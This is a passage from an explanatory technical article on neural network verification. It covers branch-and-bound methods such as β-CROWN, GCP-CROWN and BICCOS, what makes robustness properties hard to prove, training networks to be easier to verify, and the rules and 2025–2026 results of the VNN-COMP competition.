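The verifier could also have divided the square itself. Halving it along x1 gives an upper bound of 4/3 where x1 ≤ 0 and 8/3 where x1 ≥ 0. The second bound is lower than 3 because z1 and z2 now range only from −1 to 2, which makes both triangles smaller. Halving the x1 ≥ 0 region along x2 gives a bound of 2.5 on each side, just enough to prove the claim, again with three discarded cases.

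The neuron splits in the table also prove the stricter claim y ≤ 2. Halving inputs would never finish, because some case always contains the corner x1 = x2 = 1. In a small square of width w at that corner, neuron 2 is unstable and the upper bound is 2 + w/2, which is above 2 for every w > 0. The general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues avoids such endless searches by stopping once the bound is within a small tolerance of the true optimum.

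The number of inputs matters more in practice. Halving the range of each input once gives 32 cases for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but 2^3072 cases for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072. In a follow-up paper, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) reported that splitting on ReLUs could handle convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed.

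The 2017 experiments on ACAS Xu showed little difference between the two kinds of split. Halving inputs helped mainly because it let the verifier use the quick trial bounds. Current tools often support both. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT as splitting inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and CORA as splitting both at the same time.

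### Choosing the next neuron

A poor choice of neuron can double the number of cases without improving the worst bound. Suppose the output of the two-neuron network were 3·r1 + r2 and we wanted to prove that it never exceeds 6.5. The true maximum is 6, but CROWN's upper bound is 7.

| Split on | Bound when off | Bound when on |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Neuron 2 | 6 | 6 |

Splitting on neuron 2 proves the claim immediately, while splitting on neuron 1 leaves a case whose bound is no better than the original. Neuron 1 has three times the weight in the output, so a rule that picked the neuron with the largest weight would choose the wrong one.

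Trying every split and comparing the results is the surest way to choose, but a network with thousands of unstable neurons would need thousands of trials for each case. *Beta-CROWN* describes two faster rules. BaBSR uses a simple formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, runs bound propagation on each and keeps the one that improves the bound most. Other researchers have trained a separate neural network to make the choice. The rule needs no guarantee, because a bad choice slows verification but can't make a proof wrong.

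### How β-CROWN uses the splits

Splitting on a neuron fixes its state in each case and also constrains the inputs. For example, if neuron 1 is off, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Plain CROWN uses the state by setting r1 to 0, but it cannot use the inequality, so its last step still maximizes over the whole input region, including inputs that belong to other cases.

Suppose the verifier has to find the largest value of x1 when both neurons are off. The inputs then satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and adding these gives x1 ≤ 0. CROWN uses only the range of x1, so it returns an upper bound of 1.

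β-CROWN, the method that *Beta-CROWN* introduced in 2021, brings the inequalities into the bound through multipliers. Take any two numbers β1 and β2 that are zero or positive. Within the case, −β1·(x1 + x2) and −β2·(x1 − x2) are never negative, so adding them to x1 can only raise it:

x1 ≤ x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2) = (1 − β1 − β2)·x1 + (β2 − β1)·x2

The right-hand side is a linear expression, and CROWN's last step can take its maximum over the square.

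| β1 and β2 | Right-hand side | Upper bound on x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 | 1 |
| ¼ | ½·x1 | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | 0 |
| ¾ | −½·x1 | ½ |

With both multipliers at ½, the bound is exact. Other values give looser bounds, but none gives a false one.

The same step works at any layer of the backward pass. For an upper bound, when the pass reaches a neuron that the verifier has split on, it subtracts β from the coefficient of z if the neuron is off and adds β if it is on. The pass then continues as before and takes about as long as plain CROWN. The verifier optimizes all the multipliers and α-CROWN's slopes together by the gradient method. For fixed l and u, the best values give exactly the bound of a linear program that includes the split constraints. As with α-CROWN, improving l and u during the optimization can tighten the bound further.

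The multipliers also make the method complete without a linear-programming solver. Some combinations of splits leave no inputs at all, and plain CROWN may keep returning a finite bound for such an empty case that is too loose to discard it. Add a third neuron to the example with z3 = x1 − 0.5, and consider the case where neurons 1 and 2 are off and neuron 3 is on. No input fits, because x1 would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5. Give the first two constraints a multiplier of β and the third 2β, and their terms add up to −β:

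−β·(x1 + x2) − β·(x1 − x2) + 2β·(x1 − 0.5) = −β

Raising β therefore lowers every output's upper bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. Xu and colleagues' earlier method had no multipliers and needed a linear program to rule out such cases.

### Speed and verified accuracy

*Beta-CROWN* tested the method on three classifiers of small colour images, with 100 robustness properties for each and a limit of one hour per property. The results for the classifier called Base were:

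| Method | Mean time | Mean number of cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Bound propagation without multipliers | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN with FSB examined about 1,760 cases per second, while the linear-programming verifier needed more than two seconds for each. It won by speed, since it went through 200 times as many cases. On the classifier called Deep, the mean time fell from 2,751 seconds to under 6. The times for the older methods came from their own developers, so differences in hardware probably account for part of the gain. The last two rows share the same bounding method and differ only in how they choose neurons, and the better rule roughly halved both the time and the timeouts.

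If the search stops early, the worst bound among the open cases is still a valid bound for the whole region, so β-CROWN can serve as an incomplete verifier that improves with more running time. *Beta-CROWN* measured its verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. On a small convolutional digit classifier, CROWN reached 15.8%, PRIMA 59.8% and β-CROWN 72.7%. No verifier could have exceeded 73.2%, given the counterexamples an attack had found.

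Unlike PRIMA, β-CROWN is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier within each case, but it made up for this by examining many cases. On a digit classifier trained on attacked images, it verified 70.5% of images at about 21 seconds each, while a method based on semidefinite programming verified 43.4% at more than 20 hours each. On a larger colour-image classifier with similar training, β-CROWN verified 46.5% of images, but the upper limit set by the attack was 65%.

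### Cuts from a MIP solver in GCP-CROWN

β-CROWN failed to verify some properties that a MIP solver proved easily, occasionally without splitting. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributed the solver's success to cutting planes, or cuts, which are constraints that tighten the relaxation without excluding any values the real network can produce. The joint constraint r1 + r2 ≤ 2 from the previous section is a cut for the two-neuron example.

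Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for each split. Since 2 − r1 − r2 is never negative,

y ≤ r1 + r2 + β·(2 − r1 − r2) = (1 − β)·(r1 + r2) + 2β.

CROWN bounds r1 + r2 by 3, so y is at most 3 − β for any β from 0 to 1. Setting β to ½ proves y ≤ 2.5 without any splits, and setting it to 1 proves y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. A cut can combine the inputs and outputs of neurons in any layers and the binary variables δ from the MIP encoding. Earlier bound propagation methods could not use cuts this general.

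GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from the commercial solver CPLEX, which runs on CPUs with its own splitting switched off, while branch and bound runs on the GPU and collects new cuts as they arrive. The cuts are valid for the original problem, so they are also valid for every case split from it. The verifier takes the easiest open cases first and leaves the harder ones until more cuts are available. If CPLEX finds no cuts in time, the method works the same way as β-CROWN.

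On the Base classifier, the mean number of cases fell from 208,018 to 2,581, and the mean time fell from 118 seconds to 4. GCP-CROWN settled all 300 properties across the three classifiers. The oval21 set is harder, and the attack left at most 27 of its 30 instances provable. Zhang and colleagues list 23 proofs for GCP-CROWN on this set (22 in their text), while the best tools in the 2021 competition each proved 11.

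### Learning cuts from finished cases with BICCOS

On a large network, a MIP solver may run out of time before it finds any cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduced BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search instead. It turns every case the verifier has proved into an inequality, much as NeuralSAT learns clauses from contradictions.

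If the verifier proves the property for all inputs that turn neurons 1 and 3 off, any counterexample must turn at least one of them on. In terms of the binary variables δ, this gives the cut δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1. The cut may exclude real network behaviour, but only where the verifier has already ruled out a counterexample.

By itself, such a cut doesn't help the rest of the search, because every other case already has at least one of the two neurons on and so satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping splits that contributed little to the proof, then reruns the bound to check that the proof still works.

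In the two-neuron example, the case with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off gives the cut δ1 ≤ δ2. But the proof doesn't need the assumption about neuron 1, because y = r1 ≤ 2 whenever neuron 2 is off. Dropping that assumption gives the stronger cut δ2 = 1, so neuron 2 must be on in any counterexample. This cut applies to every open case, including those where the verifier has not yet split on neuron 2.

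BICCOS also searches cases with few splits first, since these give shorter cuts. Before the main search, it grows several small trees of cases, each starting with a split on a different neuron. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others. After a short time, BICCOS keeps the tree it has expanded most often and discards the rest.

Zhou and colleagues reran all three methods on the same hardware. The table gives the number of instances each method proved, and the last column gives the most any verifier could have proved.

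| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The MIP cuts helped on the smaller oval22 networks but not on the two image benchmarks with larger networks. BICCOS solved five or six more instances on each of the larger two, but as many as 43 provable cifar100 instances remained unsolved. The gain was larger on the colour-image classifier mentioned above, where verified accuracy rose from 47.5% with β-CROWN to 49% with GCP-CROWN and 54.5% with BICCOS.

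### Clip-and-Verify

Recomputing l and u for every neuron in every case helped BaBSB a great deal, but it takes a lot of computation when the verifier has to examine thousands of cases per second. *Clip-and-Verify* describes the lack of a fast way to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons as a remaining gap in neural network verification. It uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample.

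The two-neuron example illustrates the idea. CROWN's backward pass shows that y ≤ x1 + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only where x1 is greater than 0.5. The verifier can therefore ignore three quarters of the square. In the remaining strip, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, and the upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8·z + 0.4. The new bound is

y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

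which proves the claim without splitting on a neuron. The clipping reused a linear bound that the first pass had already computed.

The developers of α,β-CROWN added the method to their verifier in 2025 and use it with both input and neuron splits. They say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that it reduced both the problem size and the total running time by more than 50% on neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state. This is their own figure for one application, and the reduction may well differ on other networks.

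### Beyond ReLU with GenBaB

A single split makes a ReLU exact. Splitting the input range of a smooth function such as the logistic curve never makes it exact, but still helps because a straight line fits a short stretch of curve better than a long one.

For the square function z² with z between −1 and 1, the line joining the two end points is up to 1 above the curve. Splitting at 0 gives two lines that are at most ¼ above it, and splitting each half again reduces the gap to 1/16. The gap never reaches zero, so a verifier may keep splitting forever if the true maximum lies exactly at the limit. The verifier can still prove a property that holds with some margin. *Beta-CROWN* acknowledges that completeness is difficult to guarantee for such functions.

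GenBaB extends the branch and bound of α,β-CROWN to general nonlinear functions. The underlying bound propagation library already handled sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions, and transformer layers. Ladner and colleagues list GenBaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among the methods in the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN.

### How the number of cases grows

If no case closes early, splitting on n neurons produces 2^n cases. At the speed β-CROWN reached on the Base classifier, a verifier can process about six million cases in an hour, enough to split on roughly 20 neurons. A computer a thousand times faster would add only about ten neurons. Branch and bound works on networks with thousands of unstable neurons only because most cases close after far fewer splits.

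Sometimes cases don't close early. Suppose a network consists of k separate copies of the two-neuron example, each with its own pair of inputs, and its output is the sum of their outputs. The true maximum is 2k, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 2k + 0.5. CROWN's bound for each copy is 3 until splits bring it down to 2. A single copy left at 3 makes the total bound at least 2k + 1, so a case can't close until the verifier has brought every copy's bound down to 2. Each copy needs three cases, so the verifier needs 3^k in total, whatever order it splits the neurons in.

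| Copies | Neurons | Cases | Time at 1,760 cases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 10 | 20 | 59,049 | 34 seconds |
| 20 | 40 | 3.5 billion | 23 days |
| 30 | 60 | 2 × 10^14 | 3,700 years |

Solving the copies separately would take only 3k cases, but branch and bound on the whole network doesn't exploit their independence. If a MIP solver or some other method found the cut r1 + r2 ≤ 2, applying it to each copy would prove the claim with no splits. BICCOS would be less effective here because a proof of any one case needs at least one split in every copy. Its first cuts would therefore each involve at least k neurons and exclude very few of the remaining patterns.

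## Why network size alone does not determine difficulty

Twenty copies of the two-neuron network have only 40 neurons, yet branch and bound needs billions of cases to prove a tight limit on their total output. The VNN-COMP 2026 results show the same mismatch between size and difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT proved 15 of 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On a control network with 275 parameters, PyRAT found eight counterexamples but proved nothing, although the two leading tools each proved 68 properties. PyRAT had about 20 minutes per property on VGG16 and under half a minute on the small network, but VGG16 has about 500,000 times as many parameters.

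### What makes a property hard to prove

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the total, because a verifier never has to split a stable one. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need splitting, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it. In the worst case, a verifier must check 2^100 activation patterns for the first network and 2^200 for the second.

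Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region. In the two-neuron example, the input x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.2 gives z1 = 0.7 and z2 = 0.3. If each input can change by up to ε, z1 and z2 can each change by up to 2ε. Neuron 1 is therefore stable when ε is at most 0.35, and neuron 2 when ε is at most 0.15.

| ε | Range of z1 | Range of z2 | Unstable neurons | CROWN's upper bound on y | True maximum |
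|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.1 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A smaller ε leaves fewer unstable neurons to split and shrinks the triangle relaxations of those that remain. At ε = 0.1, the network is linear over the whole input region, so the first bound is exact.

The number of inputs matters because changing each input by up to ε can move a first-layer neuron's sum by up to ε times the total of its weights' absolute values. Suppose a neuron reads all 3,072 values of a small colour image, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02. Its sum can move by about 0.5 in either direction at ε = 2/255, a change to the image that no viewer would notice, and by about 1.9 at ε = 8/255. Having many inputs also makes it impractical to split the input region itself.

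Depth adds to the difficulty because the looser bounds in later layers make more stable neurons look unstable. In digit classifiers that Xiao and colleagues tested, an improved form of interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by less than 0.4% in the first two layers but by up to 36.8% in the third. Ordinary interval arithmetic overestimated it by 128.5% there.

The last factor is the margin, the distance between the limit in the property and the worst output the network can produce. The 20 copies have a true maximum of 40, and CROWN's first bound is 60. The bound drops by 1 for each copy the verifier fully splits, so the verifier can prove each case with fewer splits when the limit is looser.

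| Claim: the output never exceeds | Copies to split in each case | Cases | Time at 1,760 cases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 55 | 5 | 243 | 0.14 seconds |
| 50 | 10 | 59,049 | 34 seconds |
| 45 | 15 | 14 million | 2.3 hours |
| 40.5 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 23 days |

The network and the input region are the same in every row.

Margins also vary between images, so the same classifier can be easy to verify on one image and hard on another. The α,β-CROWN developers removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust from the CIFAR-100 benchmark. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, combines an attack with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds but never splits. On the remaining images, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but proved none of the 127 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

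### ReluSplitter

These factors usually change together, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one of them. Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, offer a way to isolate the effect of unstable neurons. Their tool, ReluSplitter, makes stable neurons in a network unstable so that a given property is harder to prove. The new network computes the same function as the original, so the inputs, the region and the margin stay the same.

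A simple identity shows how such a rewriting is possible. For any number t,

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs z. The same output can be written as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which uses two neurons. Both of their inputs range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. When z is 2, the triangle relaxation allows each of them to output anything from 0 to 0.5, so the combined output can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, although the real network always gives exactly 2. The rewritten network has only one more neuron than the original, and an extra stable neuron would have added almost no work for the verifier.

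Li and Nguyen developed the tool because many existing benchmarks had become trivial, while the harder ones often remained unsolvable. VNN-COMP has used it since 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark reuses instances from earlier competitions, including ACAS Xu, and allows three times as long for the rewritten versions.

| Tool, 2026 | Proved | Refuted | Share of 120 instances solved |
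|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 | 100% |
| vibecheck | 96 | 24 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 | 90% |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 | 78% |
| Bright | 58 | 24 | 68% |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 | 43% |
| n2v | 9 | 24 | 28% |

All seven tools found every counterexample, but the number of proofs ranged from 9 to 96. This is consistent with rewriting mainly making proofs harder, since any input that violated the property before rewriting still violates it afterward. However, the totals combine original and rewritten instances, so they don't measure how much rewriting slows each tool. The two leading tools solved every instance, which suggests that current branch and bound can still handle the added instability.

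### Training for stable neurons

If rewriting a network can make it harder to verify without changing its behaviour, training might be able to make a network easier to verify with little loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues called this approach co-design. They first penalised large weights and removed weights close to zero, two ordinary ways of simplifying a network. MIPVerify proved 89% of the full test set robust at ε = 0.1 with these changes and a limit of two minutes per digit, compared with 19% of a sample of 100 digits without them and with up to an hour for each.

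They then added a penalty for unstable neurons, the ReLU-stability loss. For a neuron with bounds l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If the neuron is clearly unstable, the product is very negative and the penalty approaches 1. With bounds of −2 and 2, for example, it is 0.995. Simply counting unstable neurons would not work, because the count stays flat under small changes to the weights and so gives training no direction to follow. The full objective is the usual training loss on attacked images plus a chosen multiple of the penalties for all neurons. Interval arithmetic supplies l and u because it is fast enough to run at every training step.

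In one comparison on digit images, a strong penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but it lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. Weaker penalties made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The table shows the results with a limit of two minutes per image. Both versions of each network, with and without the penalty, already included the simpler improvements.

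| Dataset and ε | Stability loss | Accuracy on unaltered images | Withstood an attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | No | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| | Yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| | Yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| | Yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

The trade-off is favourable for digits but less so for colour photographs, where the network became easier to verify partly because it became a worse classifier. At ε = 8/255, the verifier proved nearly three times as many images robust, but ordinary accuracy fell by ten points and fewer images withstood the attack.

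Size still had an effect. A larger digit classifier trained for ε = 0.3 withstood the attack on 93.25% of images, slightly more than the smaller one, but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.60% within the time limit, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network. Part of the difference may come from training, because memory limits forced Xiao and colleagues to use looser bounds for the larger network.

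### Interval-based training and MTL-IBP

Interval-based training, or IBP (interval bound propagation), builds verification into the training objective. For each training image, interval arithmetic gives every class a lowest and a highest possible score over the whole region around it. Training then minimizes the usual loss, calculated as if the correct class had its lowest score and every other class its highest. This favours weights that keep even these crude intervals narrow, and a network with such weights usually has fewer unstable neurons.

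The interval loss is often far too pessimistic, which costs accuracy. MTL-IBP mixes it with the loss on an attacked image:

loss = (1 − λ)·(loss on the attacked image) + λ·(interval loss)

The true worst-case loss is at least the attack loss, since an attack may miss the worst input in the region, and at most the interval loss. λ is the weight on the interval loss, and a larger λ makes training favour provability more. If the attack loss is 0.5, the interval loss is 2.1 and λ is 0.1, the combined loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.66.

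Even with such training, verifying a network can take longer than training it. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified-training methods, gives times for CROWN-IBP, which tightens the interval bounds with a backward pass. For a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, training took about 7.5 hours and certification about 53. At 8/255, certification took under six hours, though perhaps on different hardware. A larger ε makes any fixed network harder to verify, but training for a larger ε probably makes the network's behaviour simpler and therefore easier to verify.

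### The Challenging Certified Training benchmark

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed a benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026 built on six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. In the table, standard accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and certified accuracy means the same as verified accuracy.

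| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

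Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, usually with other architectures. The benchmark includes no CNN-7 trained this way, so the exact accuracy lost by training for provable robustness is unknown, but the loss is clearly large at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, which used about 35 days of computing time. At ε = 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts and lowered certified accuracy by almost six points. The wide network may still be more robust, since its certified accuracy would be 74.6% if every undecided property were true, against 72.6% for the narrower one. At ε = 8/255, the extra width made almost no difference to the timeouts. Kaulen concluded that verification is becoming a major bottleneck, since better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees in a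 reasonable time.

For the competition, he selected ten properties per network, spread across four bands of running time. Of the 60 instances, 18 had previously timed out. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN solved 38 (63.3%), proving 27 and refuting 11. vibecheck solved 33, also refuting 11. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples too but proved nothing. The selection was deliberately difficult. α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of the full set with a longer time limit.

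### Whether provable networks are the ones people use

Most developers train for accuracy alone, so results on networks trained to be easier to verify may not carry over to the ones they deploy. Many of the competition's networks were trained in ways that make verification easier. The CIFAR-100 classifiers used CROWN during training, and the object detector in the YOLO benchmark was trained on adversarial examples with a penalty on large weights. A network trained to be verified by one method may also be hard to verify with another. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Raghunathan and colleagues, whose certification method worked much less well on networks trained for a different method.

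Supporters of co-design answer that developers who need a proof can choose a network that can be verified. Albarghouthi named two routes to larger proofs, better solvers and training verification-friendly networks. Xiao and colleagues suspected that most networks have more capacity than they need, so training can remove some of it without much harm. They designed their method to work with any standard training procedure and to help exact verifiers in general.

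Training a network to be easier to verify works well for a small controller or a digit reader, where accuracy drops only slightly and the developer can retrain. It works much less well for colour photographs at ε = 8/255, where the certified networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images. It also does little for someone who wants a guarantee about a network already in use.

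## How VNN-COMP works and who has won

In most of the comparisons described so far, the developers of one verifier chose the networks, the computer and the time limits. At VNN-COMP, the organisers run every verifier themselves, on the same instances and under published rules. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) write in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the competition aims to compare tools fairly and objectively, standardise their interfaces and give the field a meeting point.

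Several organisers also enter tools. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University works on vibecheck and nnenum, Tobias Ladner on CORA, and Konstantin Kaulen on SuperSimple. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the totals.

### From proposal to verdict

A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 images to check. The competing teams propose many of the benchmarks. In 2026 the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the main ranking, and researchers at Stony Brook proposed three. The teams then vote on the proposed benchmarks. A benchmark with votes from at least half the teams enters the regular track, which decides the main ranking, and any other with at least one vote enters a separate extended track.

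Proposers supply each network in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and each property in VNN-LIB, a language that describes what a counterexample would look like. According to VNN-COMP's website, proposers also provide a way to generate instances from a random seed. In 2025, teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final instances, which made it harder to tune a tool to individual instances.

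The VNN-LIB format affects which properties a benchmark can include. The ml4acopf benchmark, for example, has networks that predict how to run an electricity grid, and its properties involve sines and cosines. The original version of VNN-LIB could not express these, so the benchmark's proposers built the calculation into the network. Version 2.0, new in 2026, supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks.

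All tools run on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. In 2025 and 2026 a team could choose among three:

- 64 virtual processors and no GPU
- 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory
- 8 virtual processors and a V100 GPU with 16 GB of memory

Each instance has its own time limit, and the rules cap the sum of the limits at six hours per benchmark. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded the cap, LinearizeNN at 15 hours and ml4acopf at 11.5. A tool that used all its time on the regular track would run for about five and a half days. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start, between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds in 2026, and adjust the time limits accordingly.

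### How the points add up

A tool earns 10 points for each instance it correctly proves or refutes, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and earns nothing if it stops without an answer or runs out of time. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If it does, the other tool is wrong.

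The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 and any tool with a negative total gets zero. On SoundnessBench, a 2026 benchmark with 60 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 59 and got one wrong, which gave it 590 − 150 = 440 points. vibecheck solved 53 and made no mistakes, so its 530 points scaled to 100 and α,β-CROWN's 440 scaled to 83.

The final score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so the maximum in 2026 was 2,400. Every benchmark counts equally, however many instances it has. One more solved instance was therefore worth about 8.3 points on cersyve, which has 12 instances and concerns safety certificates for control systems, but about 0.09 on safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances and concerns sentence classifiers.

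A score of 100 on a benchmark means that no tool did better, but many instances may still be unsolved. On the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by solving 63.3% of the instances.

### How the rules changed

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2020 | First competition, after a workshop in 2019 |
| 2021 | ONNX and VNN-LIB become the standard formats |
| After 2022 | Larger penalty for wrong answers |
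| 2024 | Separate regular and extended tracks |
| 2025 | No more bonus points for speed |
| 2026 | VNN-LIB 2.0, stricter checks on counterexamples, public evaluation software |

Until 2025, faster tools earned extra points. Now speed affects the score only if a tool runs out of time. PyRAT and NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, both earned 10 points on the first ACAS Xu instance of 2026, although PyRAT took 2 seconds and NNV took 98. The new scoring rewards tools that solve more instances, but the ranking no longer shows which of two tools is faster.

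Running the network once was not always enough to check a counterexample. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another because of small numerical differences. The organisers therefore calculated the 2025 results twice, with and without a small tolerance, and only fifth and sixth place swapped.

Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted a slightly relaxed one. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output, recomputed with fixed software, violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and shows that any tool that claimed a proof was wrong. If the output violates the property only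 within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses any.

### The rankings

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. (The first contest, in 2020, did not rank the tools.) The table gives the places for 2025, from Kaulen and colleagues, and the full results of the 2026 regular track, from Ladner and colleagues. The organisers count an instance as proved if the tool reported that the property holds and no other tool refuted it.

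| Tool | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | Score 2026 | Proved | Refuted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | – | 2 | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 7 | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
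| n2v | – | 8 | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 10 | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 13 | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, vibecheck 92% and PyRAT 79%. The same three tools led the extended track in the same order.

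NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of the penalty for wrong answers. It solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances but got 86 wrong, so it scored zero on that benchmark. If it had returned no verdict on those 86, it would have scored 89.2 there and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT overall. Agate, an unfinished tool by one independent developer, had a very large error count, much of it caused by a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

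The total also favours tools that support many kinds of network. Bright accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and scored on 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11, Bright earned 1000.5 points and PyRAT earned 995.4. PyRAT's lead of more than 800 points in the final ranking comes entirely from benchmarks that Bright didn't enter.

### From processors to graphics chips

Reluplex and MIPVerify ran on CPUs. In 2025, four of the seven ranked tools used a machine with a GPU, and in 2026, ten of the 13 did. The other three finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026, like those in 2025, combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. The winning entry still needs a Gurobi licence for certain benchmarks.

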